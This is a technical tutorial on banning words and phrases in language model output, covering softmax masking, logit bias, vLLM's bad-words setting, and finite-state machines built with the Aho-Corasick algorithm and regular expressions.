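# Banning phrases in language model output with token penalties, finite-state machines and grammars

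## How a language model picks words and where a ban acts

A phrase ban keeps a chosen word, phrase or pattern out of a language model's output. As the model generates text, it scores every possible next piece. Before one is selected, a small program lowers some of the scores or rules some pieces out. This requires no further training, which would change the model's parameters, and no instruction in the prompt about the ban. It also differs from a filter, which checks the text after it is finished.

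### The generation loop

Language models work on tokens. A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of a word, and each model has a fixed list of them, its vocabulary, with tens of thousands of entries or more. Given the text so far, the model computes one number for every token in the vocabulary. This raw score is the token's logit. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

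$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

Here $u_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats these steps until it draws a special end token or the text reaches a length limit.

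*Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives an example with a vocabulary of four tokens. After the words "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax converts these to probabilities of .44, .33, .15 and .08.

Most systems adjust these numbers before the draw. One setting is the temperature, $\tau$. The software divides every logit by $\tau$ before applying the softmax. At $\tau = 0.5$, "all" rises from .44 to .59 and "that" falls to .02. At $\tau = 0.1$, "all" reaches .95. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution, and at $\tau = 10$ the four tokens are almost equally likely.

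The other common setting, top-p or nucleus sampling, cuts off the tail of improbable tokens. A real vocabulary holds thousands of tokens that make no sense at a given point, and although each is very improbable, together they come up often enough to spoil sentences. Lecture slides from the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* show a sentence about Paris that runs on into "accordion Tuesday gravel". *Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding* (2024) defines top-p sampling as keeping only the most probable tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold $p$. With $p = 0.9$ in the example, "all", "the" and "your" have a combined probability of .92, so they stay in and "that" drops out.

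### Masks, hard bans and soft bans

Top-p already removes tokens from the draw. A ban does the same on a different criterion: it removes a token because of what the text would then contain, however probable the token is. The set of tokens that the software gives zero probability at one step is the mask. To apply it, the software replaces the logit of each token in the mask with minus infinity, and since $e^{-\infty} = 0$, the softmax does the rest. With "all" in the mask, the textbook example becomes:

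| Token | Logit | Probability | Logit after mask | Probability after mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | .44 | −∞ | 0 |
| the | 0.9 | .33 | 0.9 | .59 |
| your | 0.1 | .15 | 0.1 | .26 |
| that | −0.5 | .08 | −0.5 | .15 |

The three surviving tokens had a combined probability of .56, which is called the remaining mass. The softmax in effect divides each survivor's old probability by the remaining mass, so their proportions do not change, and "the" is about 2.2 times as likely as "your" before and after. If the remaining mass is close to 1, the mask hardly alters the step, but if it is close to 0, the next token has to come from those the model considered very unlikely. Over a long text, the rescaling can add up to a distortion of the whole, even when its effect at each step seems harmless.

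The notation in published papers can mislead someone who implements the mask. Willard and Louf (2023), in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, write the mask as a row of zeros and ones that multiplies the model's output. *GRID* (2026), a paper on generating database queries, uses the same formula for logits but adds that the code sets the masked positions to minus infinity. Multiplying a logit by zero would not ban the token, because a token with a logit of zero can still be picked. In the example, multiplying by zero would raise the probability of "that" from .08 to .13.

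The result also depends on whether the mask is applied before or after top-p. If the mask comes first and removes "all", then "the" and "your" together reach only 0.85, so a top-p threshold of 0.9 also admits "that", a token from the tail that the same threshold excluded before the ban. Applying top-p first avoids this, but the mask may then remove every token that top-p kept, leaving the sampler nothing to draw. Temperature doesn't affect the ban, because minus infinity divided by any positive number is still minus infinity.

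A small function between the model and the sampler applies the mask. In vLLM, a program for running language models on servers, this function is called a logits processor. It takes the tokens generated so far and the logits for the next token, and returns altered logits. The vLLM processor for "bad words" uses minus infinity as its penalty.

A ban of that sort is a *hard ban*, which gives the phrase zero probability. A *soft ban* subtracts a finite amount from the logit, so the phrase becomes less likely but remains possible. Subtracting 2 from the logit of "all" lowers its probability from .44 to about .10. Whether that is low enough depends on how often the model faces this choice. Over ten such choices, it would still pick "all" at least once about two times in three. An output that contains a banned pattern is a *violation* under either kind of ban.

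### Phrases are strings, and the sampler works on tokens

A ban list contains strings of characters, but the mask applies to entries in the vocabulary, and a banned string rarely matches a single entry. *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation* (Jon, Variš and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the software splits "decoding" into "_deco" and "ding", and "beam search" into "_be", "am" and "_search", where the underscore marks a preceding space. Masking all five pieces at every step would stop both phrases, but it would also block every other word that needs "ding" or "am". To ban only "beam search", the software has to allow "_be" and then "am", and mask "_search" only when it would come right after them.

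A single word can also correspond to several tokens. In an experiment on removing offensive language, *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* (2024) took a list of bad words and added a copy of each with a leading space, since the model encodes the two versions differently. The list came to 871 distinct tokens, some of which are objectionable only next to certain others. The right mask therefore depends on the text already written, so the software must track how much of a banned phrase has appeared.

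### Finite-state machines

The usual device for this is a finite-state machine, also called a finite automaton. It has a fixed set of states, reads text one symbol at a time, and changes state by rule after each symbol. Willard and Louf use the formal definition $(Q, \Sigma, \delta, q_0, F)$, where $Q$ is the set of states, $\Sigma$ is the alphabet, $\delta$ is the transition function that gives the next state for each state and symbol, $q_0$ is the start state, and $F$ is the set of accept states, in which the text may end.

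Two states are enough to ban a doubled exclamation mark:

| State | Meaning | On reading "!" | On reading any other character |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | the last character was not "!" | go to state 1 | stay in state 0 |
| 1 | the last character was "!" | no move: violation | go to state 0 |

Both states are accept states, since a text may end with one exclamation mark. The machine stores only the number of its current state, which is enough for this ban. In state 0, the software masks any token that contains "!!". In state 1, it also masks every token that begins with "!". After the sampler draws a token, the machine reads the token's characters and ends up in the state that determines the next mask.

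The same arrangement can force a format as well as forbid a phrase. In an example from Willard and Louf, the machine accepts decimal numbers and the vocabulary consists of "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". At the start, the software masks only "A". If the sampler draws ".2", the number already has a decimal point, so the software masks "." and ".2" along with "A", which leaves "42" and "1".

A grammar can also describe nesting, such as brackets inside brackets to any depth, which a finite-state machine cannot track because it has a fixed number of states. Software that enforces a grammar therefore uses a pushdown automaton, a finite-state machine with a stack that records which brackets or other structures are still open.

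### What people ban

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) tested how much banning profanity would reduce toxic output from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They set the probability of every word on a public list of profanity, slurs and swearwords to zero during sampling. This was less effective than further training on clean text.

Other uses require bans on patterns more than on individual words. To keep personal data such as telephone numbers out of replies, an operator has to ban every string with a certain format. To prevent copying, the operator has to ban long runs of words from a protected text while still allowing each word on its own. An application without tools may also mask the marker that opens a tool call (a request from the model to run another program) throughout its output. Some bans are a matter of taste and target stock phrases that a model repeats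 until readers tire of them.

### From beam search to sampling

Bans of this kind came out of machine translation, where the aim was to find one highly probable sentence rather than to draw tokens at random. Greedy search, which always takes the most probable next word, can miss a more probable sentence. In an example from Suchanek's lecture slides, *Constrained Decoding*, the name "Josephine Baker" is followed by "was" with probability .3 and "emigrated" with probability .2. Greedy search takes "was" and arrives at "Josephine Baker was born in America", which has a total probability of .018. Beam search extends several unfinished sentences at once and keeps only the best few at every step. With room for two, it also keeps "emigrated" and finds "Josephine Baker emigrated to France", which has a total probability of .020.

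The first constraints on beam search required certain words to appear. Hokamp and Liu (2017), in *Lexically Constrained Decoding for Sequence Generation Using Grid Beam Search*, let a translator or a glossary supply the required phrases, and grouped candidates by how many of the required tokens each already contained. The amount of computation grew in proportion to the number of constraints. Post and Vilar (2018), in *Fast Lexically Constrained Decoding with Dynamic Beam Allocation for Neural Machine Translation*, divided a beam of fixed size among the groups, so the amount of computation no longer depended on the number of constraints. Both methods had to track partly generated phrases. When a candidate began a required phrase and then departed from it, Post and Vilar's program reset its record of that phrase, and a program that bans phrases needs to do the same kind of tracking.

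Forbidden words, or negative constraints, came into regular use with paraphrasing. Hu, Rudinger and colleagues (*PARABANK*, 2019) built a large collection of English paraphrases by translating Czech sentences into English while barring words from the existing English version. With "occur" barred, "How often do earthquakes occur?" became "How often are earthquakes happening?" Kajiwara (*Negative lexically constrained decoding for paraphrase generation*, 2019) had a model first identify the words that ought to change and then barred those. Forbidding words is simpler than requiring them, because the model doesn't have to fit a given word naturally into the sentence. Jon and colleagues observe that with negative constraints alone, the beam-search method amounts to filtering out candidates. Hu, Khayrallah and colleagues (*Improved Lexically Constrained Decoding for Translation and Monolingual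 Rewriting*, 2019) did this by giving a forbidden word an infinite penalty before the search picked its best candidates. For longer phrases they used a trie, a tree in which phrases with the same beginning share a branch, and blocked a word only where it would complete a forbidden phrase.

*NEUROLOGIC DECODING* (2020) then combined required and banned words in logical formulas. For instance, a formula could require a recipe to mention garlic and either "beef" or "steak", and forbid it to mention pork. The program discarded any candidate that could no longer satisfy the formula. In the paper's experiments, a GPT-2 model trained on hundreds of thousands of recipes still added ingredients that were not on the list, which is a reason to enforce such rules during generation.

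Beam search remains in use for such tasks, and *Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy* (2026) proposes a correction for a bias in Hokamp and Liu's algorithm. For most other writing, Jurafsky and Martin note that people prefer the more varied text that sampling produces. The ban carried over to sampling with little change, since an infinite penalty in beam search is equivalent to a logit of minus infinity in sampling. Gehman and colleagues masked words in top-p sampling in 2020, and Willard and Louf's 2023 paper used a finite-state machine to determine which tokens to mask.

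Beam search keeps several candidate sentences, so if a ban on "born" removes "Josephine Baker was born", the candidate with "emigrated" can replace it. An ordinary sampler lacks these alternatives because it keeps only one text. Once it has drawn "was", a mask on "born" can change only what comes after "was", even if the remaining continuations are awkward.

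## Blocking tokens with a fixed penalty

The simplest way to ban a token is to add the same constant, called a *logit bias*, to its logit at every step, regardless of the text so far. A negative bias makes the token less likely, and a positive one makes it more likely. The method needs no finite-state machine and only one addition per listed token at each step. But it works on vocabulary entries rather than words, which causes most of its failures.

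### What a given bias does to a probability

Suppose a token has logit $u$ and probability $P$, and let $R$ stand for the sum of $e^{u_j}$ over all the other tokens. The softmax gives

$$P = \frac{e^u}{e^u + R}$$

Adding a bias $b$ multiplies the token's own term by $e^b$ and leaves $R$ as it was. Dividing top and bottom by $e^u + R$ then gives the new probability in terms of the old one:

$$P' = \frac{e^u e^b}{e^u e^b + R} = \frac{P e^b}{1 - P + P e^b}$$

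A bias of −5 lowers the probability of a token with $P = 0.6$ to about 1.0%. Since $e^{-5}$ is about 0.0067, the numerator is $0.6 \times 0.0067 \approx 0.0040$ and the denominator is $0.4 + 0.0040 = 0.4040$. A bias of −100 lowers the probability to about $6 \times 10^{-44}$, which is effectively zero.

The same result is easier to use in terms of odds, $P/(1-P)$. A bias multiplies the odds by $e^b$, whatever $P$ was, so a bias of −5 divides them by about 148. That is plenty for a token with a probability of 60%, but much less effective on one that the model was nearly certain to produce:

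| Probability before | Bias −1 | Bias −5 | Bias −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.37% | 0.007% | 0.00005% |
| 60% | 36% | 1.0% | 0.007% |
| 99% | 97% | 40% | 0.45% |

Lowering a token's probability from 99% to 1% takes a bias of about −9.2. Stock phrases tend to have high probabilities at particular points in a text, so a soft ban tuned to a token's average probability is weakest at those points. When several tokens get the same bias, $P$ in the formula is their combined probability.

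Temperature changes the strength of a soft ban. If the software adds the bias before dividing by the temperature, a bias of −5 at a temperature of 0.5 has the effect of −10.

A bias of −100 still differs from a logit of minus infinity in one case, when another rule, such as a required format, has already removed every other token. Then $P = 1$, so the formula returns 1 for any finite $b$ and the sampler draws the banned token. With minus infinity, the sampler would have no token to draw, and the program would have to handle an error instead of a banned token in the output.

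Many services also offer a presence penalty and a frequency penalty, which are easy to confuse with a logit bias. They lower the logits of tokens that have already appeared in the text, so they don't prevent a word's first occurrence. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page lists a range of −2 to 2 for both.

### Banning one word

The setting takes token numbers, called IDs, and not text. To ban a word, an operator therefore has to find every token that can produce it:

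1. Write out the word's forms. "Time" can come with or without a leading space, in lower case, with a capital or all in capitals, and in the singular or plural, which makes twelve strings.
2. Run each string through the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. It has to be the tokenizer of the model in question.
3. If a string comes out as a single token, give that token a bias of −100. If it comes out as several, set it aside, because a fixed bias is the wrong tool for it.
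4. Generate some text from prompts that normally produce the word, and search the output for the forms that step 1 left out.

OpenAI's current help article works through the first three steps for the prompt "Once upon a". Its code looks up "time" with and without a leading space and sets both tokens to −100. The lookup function raises an error if the text isn't a single token, so it is also a convenient check for step 3. OpenAI's reference describes −100 as a ban, but here it applies only to those two tokens. The article warns that the word can still appear with other capitals or as a sequence of other tokens.

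An earlier version of OpenAI's article *Using logit bias to define token probability* gave the two IDs as 2435 and 640. Anyone who copies such IDs into a configuration file should record which model they belong to, because under a different tokenizer they refer to unrelated tokens, and the request may suppress the wrong text without raising an error.

Even a correct list affects more than the word itself. If a tokenizer builds "timekeeper" from "time" and "keeper", the bias on "time" also blocks "timekeeper". OpenAI's second example discourages "pot" in a sentence about making soup, and according to the article, the model might write "saucepan" instead. That substitution is fine if the goal is to ban the word, but not if the goal is to ban the subject.

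### Words made of several tokens

*Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025), a paper on removing overused phrases from model output, illustrates the main weakness of the method with the word "catatonic". Suppose the tokenizer splits it into "cat" and "atonic". A bias of −100 on "cat" blocks "catatonic", but also "cat" and every other word whose first token is "cat".

Some published advice recommends penalizing every token in a word. *What is Logit Bias and how to use it*, a guide from the software vendor Vellum, shows how to keep the word "stupid" out of a chatbot's replies. The word is tokens 267 and 16263 without a leading space and the single token 18754 with one, and the guide's code sets the bias on all three to −100. Penalizing 18754 works as intended because that token produces only "stupid" or longer words that begin with it. Penalizing 267 to block the form without a space also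 removes a building block of many harmless words, since OpenAI's tokenizers generally give such low numbers to very common fragments.

An operator may never notice the losses from a short ban list, but they add up as the list grows. Paech and colleagues found that writing quality collapses when a token ban list has thousands of entries.

### Blocking only the last token

The usual repair works as in the "beam search" example: the software blocks the last token of a banned sequence only when the earlier ones have just come out. Serving libraries, the programs that run models and answer requests, commonly call this setting "bad words". The code in vLLM follows earlier code from Transformers, the model library of the company Hugging Face, and works as follows at each step:

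- If a banned sequence has only one token, the code adds minus infinity to that token's logit at every step. This is a fixed penalty like the one above, without the limit of −100.
- If a banned sequence has $n$ tokens, the code compares the last $n - 1$ tokens of the output with the first $n - 1$ tokens of the sequence. If they match, it adds minus infinity to the logit of the sequence's last token. If they differ, it adds zero.

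To block "catatonic", the mask covers "atonic" only when the latest token is "cat". The sampler can still draw "cat" freely, and "atonic" after any other token.

22quinn (2025), a contributor to vLLM, tested the setting on OPT-125M, a very small model, with the prompt "Hello, my name is" and a temperature of zero. Without a ban, the model described "a student at the University of California, Berkeley". With "at the" on the list, it wrote "a student at a private school in the city", so masking one occurrence of "the" replaced a named university with an unnamed school. The "the" before "city" was allowed because it doesn't follow "at". When "school" was added to the list, the model wrote "private college" instead.

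The comparison covers only tokens the model has generated, so if a prompt ends in "at" and the output begins with "the", the code finds no match. This matters when an application has the model continue a document and prints the two parts as one, but seldom in a chat, where the reader sees the reply as a separate text.

The code also repeats the comparison for every sequence on the list at every step, so the work grows with the length of the list. One reviewer of 22quinn's code, njhill, called the approach inefficient but accepted it to get the feature into the new version of vLLM quickly, and left optimization for later.

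### What the repair still misses

Another reviewer, AlpinDale, objected that blocking only the last token "is not useful at all", and that a real ban on a string would require the server to hold back tokens and take them back when necessary. This goes too far for phrases made of ordinary words. Many words besides "the" can follow "at", and the sampler can pick one without harming the sentence. The objection is much stronger for a single word split into several tokens. Once the sampler has drawn "cat" on the way to "catatonic", the mask removes the best continuation, and few of the others make sense.

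The banned word may still appear, because the same string can usually come from more than one sequence of tokens. If the vocabulary contains "at" and "onic", the sampler can follow "cat" with those two and produce "catatonic", since the code compares token IDs, not the resulting text. In the discussion of 22quinn's code, njhill confirmed that vLLM had this limitation. Models normally give such unusual splits a low probability, but masking "atonic" raises it, because the remaining tokens, including "at", share the probability of "atonic" in proportion to their own.

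vLLM has a second gap because of how it prepares the list. It tokenizes each entry without a leading space and then with one, so that the ban works both at the start of a text and in the middle. But it keeps the version with the space only if that version has a different first token and the same number of tokens as the other. Under the tokenizer in Vellum's example, "stupid" has two tokens and " stupid" has one, so vLLM would keep the first and discard the second. The ban would then miss the form that normally appears in the middle of a sentence. Typing the space into the list doesn't help, because the code strips leading spaces before it tokenizes. A fixed bias works well only on a form that is a single token, as " stupid" is here, so adding a logit bias of −100 to that token closes the gap.

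Hugging Face leaves this preparation to the user, who passes token IDs to the library. *update docstring of SequenceBiasLogitsProcessor*, a change to the library's documentation, recommends a tokenizer option that adds the leading space, but notes that only some of the older, slower tokenizers support it. With other tokenizers, the user's list can lack the forms used mid-sentence. It is safer to print the IDs and decode them back into text before relying on them.

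None of these settings supplies capitals or plurals. "Catatonic" at the start of a sentence needs its own entry.

### Which services and libraries accept these settings

As of late 2026, the documentation of OpenAI and vLLM gives these limits:

| Software | Setting | Strength | Limit on the list | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Chat Completions | `logit_bias` | −100 to 100 | none stated | depends on the model |
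| vLLM | `logit_bias` | −100 to 100; values beyond that become −100 or 100 | none stated, but every ID must be in the vocabulary | no exclusion |
| vLLM | `bad_words` | minus infinity | a maximum in the server's configuration | no exclusion |

vLLM counts the `bad_words` maximum after tokenization. A word that enters the list both with and without a leading space therefore uses up two places.

Hosted reasoning models, which generate working before their answer, may not accept a logit bias. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure, listed `logit_bias` among the parameters that reasoning models do not support in its documentation from the time of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. According to an unofficial reference, *openai chat completions*, OpenAI's reasoning models from o1 to GPT-5.2 return an error when a request contains it. Restrictions on some other settings have since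 loosened. GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p when the request turns reasoning off, according to a table that users compiled in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, but the table does not include logit bias in that exception.

OpenAI documents `logit_bias` on a reference page whose examples use GPT-6.2 Astra, but warns that support for parameters can differ between models, "particularly for newer reasoning models". It doesn't list which models accept a bias, so an operator has to find out with a test request. Even if the request returns no error, the bias may not have been applied. Nette's *Options and Reasoning Effort*, the manual of a programming library that connects to several services, reports that the newest Claude models and OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 on return an error for an unsupported temperature setting, while Gemini and DeepSeek silently ignore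 it. A service that treated logit bias in the second way would accept the ban and not apply it. A better test is to ban a token that the model almost always produces for a given prompt and check whether it disappears.

Operators who run an open-weight model themselves face less of this uncertainty. vLLM applies the same checks to reasoning models as to other models. It rejects `logit_bias` when the server uses speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by having a faster method draft several tokens ahead for the main model to check together. vLLM still accepts `bad_words` in this case, so these servers can ban words that way. It rejects both settings for diffusion language models, which refine a whole block of text at once instead of writing from left to right.

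TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's serving library, also has a `bad_words` setting. In *Use first bad_words as extra parameters, and implement min-p*, pathorn (2024) proposed using its first entries to carry unrelated sampling options. The two libraries differ more in how they handle custom rules, such as one that compares text instead of token IDs. According to NVIDIA's *Logits Processing*, TensorRT-LLM can take a new function with each request, whereas vLLM loads such functions when the server starts. A vLLM request can only switch a loaded function on and pass it arguments, such as the list of phrases to ban.

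## Turning a list of phrases into a finite-state machine

The bad-words code in vLLM misses unusual splits of a banned word and checks the whole list at every step. Matching the text instead of token IDs catches those splits. A finite-state machine built from the list removes the repeated checks, because it reads each character once however many phrases the list contains. Its state records how much of a banned phrase appears at the end of the text so far. Some states are *forbidden*, and the text must never reach them. Before building such a machine, an operator has to define exactly which texts are violations.

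### What counts as a violation

Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024) define a ban as a set of strings in *Approximately Aligned Decoding*. They assume that every continuation of a string in the set is also in the set, so a violation remains a violation whatever text follows. The sampler needs this condition because it must accept or reject each token before the rest of the text is generated. A ban on a string anywhere in the output meets the condition, since adding text after "banana" doesn't remove it.

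A rule against syntax errors needs more care, because unfinished code can break it and later become valid. The text `print("hello"` is invalid until the model adds the closing bracket, so a sampler that treated it as a violation would have to block every opening bracket. The operator should instead define a violation as code that no continuation can repair, such as a closing bracket with no matching opening bracket.

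Melcer and colleagues give a second case, profane words inside harmless ones, which text filters have wrongly blocked for decades. In April 1996, AOL's profanity filter stopped residents of the English town of Scunthorpe from creating accounts because the town's name contains an obscene word. Errors of this kind are still called the Scunthorpe problem.

A filter has the whole name and can look it up in a list of exceptions, but a sampler has to decide partway through. Suppose "sex" is banned. In "Sussex", the letters before the banned string already show that it is part of a longer word, so the software can let it through. In "sextant", nothing up to the "x" distinguishes the harmless word from the banned one. If the software allows those three letters in case "tant" follows, whether they violate the ban depends on the next character.

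### Banning a word only where it stands alone

The usual remedy for the Scunthorpe problem is to ban only the whole word. Aho and Corasick (1975), in *Efficient String Matching*, describe a library search program at Bell Laboratories with this option. A bibliographer could require a space or punctuation mark before a keyword, after it or on both sides, so that a search for "ion" didn't return "motion". The same options exist for a ban:

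| Boundary required | "ion" | "ions" | "motion" | Violation is complete at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | banned | banned | banned | the "n" |
| before | banned | banned | allowed | the "n" |
| after | banned | allowed | banned | the character after the "n" |
| both | banned | allowed | allowed | the character after the "n" |

A boundary before the word is easy to check because the preceding characters are already in the text. The start of the text also counts as a boundary. Requiring a boundary after the word changes the violation from "ion" itself to "ion" followed by a space, a punctuation mark or the end of the text. The state after "ion" is then allowed, but it isn't an accept state, so the text may not end there. In that state, the mask blocks the end token and every token that begins with a space or punctuation mark.

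The model can therefore write "ion" but can't end the word there. "The ion" becomes "The ions" or "The ionic", and the rest of the sentence has to adapt. The problem is worse for words with no common extension. Hardly any longer English word starts with "tapestry" (the plural, "tapestries", replaces the "y"), so a whole-word ban makes the model add letters that produce nonsense.

A length limit can also defeat a whole-word ban. If the server cuts off the reply right after "ion", the output ends in the banned word, even though the mask would have blocked an end token there.

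For many stock words, it works better to require a boundary only before the word. The string "delv" with a boundary in front matches "delve", "delves", "delved" and "delving", and little else apart from a few surnames. The violation is complete at the "v", so if that letter is blocked, the model can still continue "del" as "delay" or "deliver".

A list of exceptions has the same drawback as a boundary after the word. If the operator bans "sex" but exempts "sextant", the text violates the ban only once it departs from "sextant". After the model has written "sex", the mask blocks any such departure, so the model has to write "sextant".

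*Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) compares a ban on word fragments with one that takes effect only when the word is complete. Two open-weight models played the game Taboo in Italian. In Taboo, a player describes a target word without using the forbidden words on a card or related forms of them, so both methods worked with stems, the parts that a word's inflected forms share.

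The first method masked a fixed list of tokens prepared before generation. The list included every token that was the beginning of a forbidden stem and every token that began with a forbidden stem. The second method let the model finish each word, then compared the word's stem with the forbidden ones. If the stems matched, the software went back to the first token of the word and tried again.

Both methods kept the forbidden words out almost completely. Google's Gemma 3 4B, the smaller of the two models, obeyed all the rules on 98.5% of the 194 cards with the fixed list and on 96.4% with the check on complete words. Nearly all the remaining failures were descriptions that gave away the target word, which neither method blocked, so compliance is a poor reason to prefer the fixed list. The check on complete words allows harmless words that share a fragment with a forbidden one, but it takes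 more computation whenever the software has to backtrack.

### Building the machine for "banana" and "nab"

Aho and Corasick's algorithm turns any list of fixed strings into a machine that finds all of them in one pass over the text. For a ban on "banana" and "nab" anywhere in the output, the construction has six steps:

1. Create a start state, for a text that doesn't end in any part of a banned string.
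2. Add a path that spells "banana", with one state per letter: b, ba, ban, bana, banan and banana.
3. Add a path for "nab", reusing existing states wherever the new string begins like an earlier one. These two strings begin differently, so "nab" needs three new states: n, na and nab. With the start state, that makes ten.
4. Mark the states banana and nab as forbidden.
5. Give each state except the start a fallback link, for letters that don't continue its path. The link leads to the longest ending of the state's string that is also the beginning of a banned string. If there is no such ending, it leads to the start.
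6. Mark as forbidden any state whose fallback link leads to a forbidden state, working from short strings to long ones.

The fallback link of bana shows why step 5 matters. The endings of "bana" are "ana", "na" and "a". Neither banned string begins with "ana", but "nab" begins with "na", so the link leads to na. If the next letter is "n", the machine moves to banan. If it is "b", bana has no move for that letter, so the machine follows the link to na and then moves to nab, correctly detecting the "nab" in "banab". A program that returned to the start after a failed match would miss it.

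Software can work out all these moves in advance and store them in a table:

| State | Fallback | On "b" | On "a" | On "n" | On any other character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | none | b | start | n | start |
| b | start | b | ba | n | start |
| ba | start | b | start | ban | start |
| ban | n | b | bana | n | start |
| bana | na | nab: violation | start | banan | start |
| banan | n | b | banana: violation | n | start |
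| n | start | b | na | n | start |
| na | start | nab: violation | start | n | start |

The two forbidden states have no rows because the text never continues from them. The software masks any token whose characters would lead from the current state to a violation.

Step 6 changes nothing in this example, but it matters for a list such as "shell" and "he". The state for "she" is on the path to "shell", and "she" ends in the banned string "he". Without step 6, the machine would treat "she" as only a partial match for "shell" and allow "he".

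Each character on the list adds at most one state, so the number of states is at most the total number of characters plus one. Here that is 6 + 3 + 1 = 10. Phrases with the same beginning share states, which lowers the number. Aho and Corasick's example, "he", "she", "his" and "hers", has twelve letters but only ten states instead of thirteen. A list of 1,000 phrases with an average of 20 characters needs at most 20,001 states, which is a small table for a modern computer.

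The time the machine takes to read the text doesn't depend on the length of the list. With a table like the one above, the machine makes exactly one move per character. If it follows fallback links instead, which takes less memory, it makes fewer than two moves per character on average. In the library program, the algorithm replaced a search that tried each keyword in turn. Computing time fell from 0.79 to 0.18 hours with 15 keywords, and from 1.27 to 0.21 hours with 24.

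The same ten states also handle capital letters, as in "Banana" and "NAB", if the software converts each character to lower case before the machine reads it.

This short list has the Scunthorpe problem, since "nab" occurs in "unable", "reasonable" and "sustainable". Requiring a boundary before "nab" would prevent all three matches. It would also remove the link from bana to na, because "nab" would no longer match in the middle of a word. Boundaries take some extra memory. Aho and Corasick note that a class of punctuation characters gives some states many more moves to store.

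### From phrases to patterns

There are too many telephone numbers to list each one as a phrase, but a *regular expression* can describe such a set of strings compactly. For example, `[0-9]{3}-[0-9]{4}` matches any three digits, a hyphen and any four digits. A language here is any set of strings, and a *regular language* is one that a regular expression can describe. *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (2024) explains that finite-state machines accept exactly the regular languages, and that search tools such as UNIX grep turn the expression into a machine before they read any text.

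A ban must accept exactly the texts that a search would reject. If $R$ is the banned pattern and $\Sigma^*$ stands for any text, including empty text, the texts with a match form the language $\Sigma^* R\, \Sigma^*$, and the permitted texts form its *complement*. A deterministic machine for $\Sigma^* R\, \Sigma^*$ has exactly one next state for every state and character, so software can turn it into a machine for the complement just by swapping the accept states with the others.

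The swap fails on a nondeterministic machine, which can be in several states at once and accepts a text if any of them is an accept state. Such a machine can search for "!!" by staying in its start state while also following each possible match. The swap would make the start state an accept state, and since the machine is always in that state, it would accept every text, including those with "!!". Software that takes the complement by swapping therefore has to make the machine deterministic first, which can make it enormous.

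Several bans together form an *intersection*, because a permitted text must belong to the complement of every banned pattern. Software can compute the intersection by running the machines side by side and treating each combination of their states as one state. Two machines with 1,000 states each can have up to a million combinations. It is often more efficient to keep the machines separate, record one current state for each and mask every token that any of them rejects.

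However, keeping the format and ban machines separate can lead the model into a dead end. Suppose a required format allows only "approved" or "rejected", and a ban covers "reject". The format machine permits each letter up to "rejec", but the ban machine then blocks "t", the only letter the format allows next. With the full intersection, software can determine before generation that no permitted text begins with "r" and block that letter at the start. Melcer and colleagues state the corresponding assumption that token-by-token masking needs at least one allowed token after every permitted text, unless the program can go back.

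The machine determines which texts are allowed, but not how likely each one should be. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) considers a language model that is a finite-state machine with probabilities on its moves. Intersecting that model with a ban on a token would give the target distribution, which is the model's own distribution with the violating texts removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up by the same factor. This method doesn't work for neural language models in general, because they aren't finite-state machines of this kind.

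Ordinary regular expressions have no operator for a complement. In languages such as Python, programmers often use *negative lookahead*, written `(?!...)`, which checks that a pattern doesn't follow at the current position. Some engines for language models don't accept it. The syntax documentation of LLGuidance, an open-source library for enforcing grammars, lists lookahead and lookbehind among its unsupported features. XGrammar's *Lark Grammar*, a manual page for a similar library, names the regular-expression features it supports, and lookahead isn't among them. The operator then has to rewrite the pattern. For a ban on "!!", the following expression matches the permitted texts without lookahead:

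`([^!]|![^!])*!?`

The expression allows any character other than "!", or a "!" followed by a different character, any number of times, and then an optional "!" at the end. Writing such expressions by hand soon becomes impractical for longer phrases.

Direct operators for complement and intersection would avoid this. In April 2025, LLGuidance's documentation listed both as planned, with `~` for complement and `&` for intersection, so an operator should check whether the installed version accepts them. The documentation's example is meant to allow lines of letters and spaces but no empty line:

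`/[a-zA-Z \n]*/ & ~/.*\n\n.*/`

Read literally, it misses some violations. A dot in this notation matches any character except a line break, so the second expression matches only texts whose sole line breaks are the two in the middle. A text with an ordinary line break first and an empty line later doesn't match, so the complement allows it. Replacing each `.*` with `(.|\n)*` fixes this. Anyone who writes a ban as a complement should test it on texts with several lines.

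### Patterns that need millions of states

The size limit for fixed strings doesn't hold for regular expressions. Consider a ban on "a", then any 20 characters, then "c". When the next character is "c", the machine has to know whether the character 21 places earlier was an "a". Any of the last 21 characters could turn out to be the one that matters, so the machine needs a separate state for every possible combination of "a" and "not a" in those 21 places. That makes

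$$2^{21} = 2{,}097{,}152$$

allowed states, plus a forbidden one. No cleverer deterministic machine can do with fewer. If two histories differ in one place, some number of harmless characters followed by "c" produces a violation after one history and not after the other, so the two can't share a state.

A table that stores four bytes for each of the 256 possible byte values in every state would take about 2.1 GB. Grouping the characters into "a", "c" and everything else reduces this to about 25 MB. But each extra character in the gap doubles the number of states, so a gap of 40 characters would need about 2.2 trillion states.

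The problem is the exact length of the gap, as a comparison with similar patterns shows:

| Between "a" and "c" | What the machine has to record | Allowed states |
|---|---|---|
| any number of characters | whether an "a" has appeared | 2 |
| at most 20 characters | the distance from the latest "a" | 22 |
| at least 20 characters | the distance from the first "a" | 22 |
| exactly 20 characters | which of the last 21 characters were "a" | 2,097,152 |

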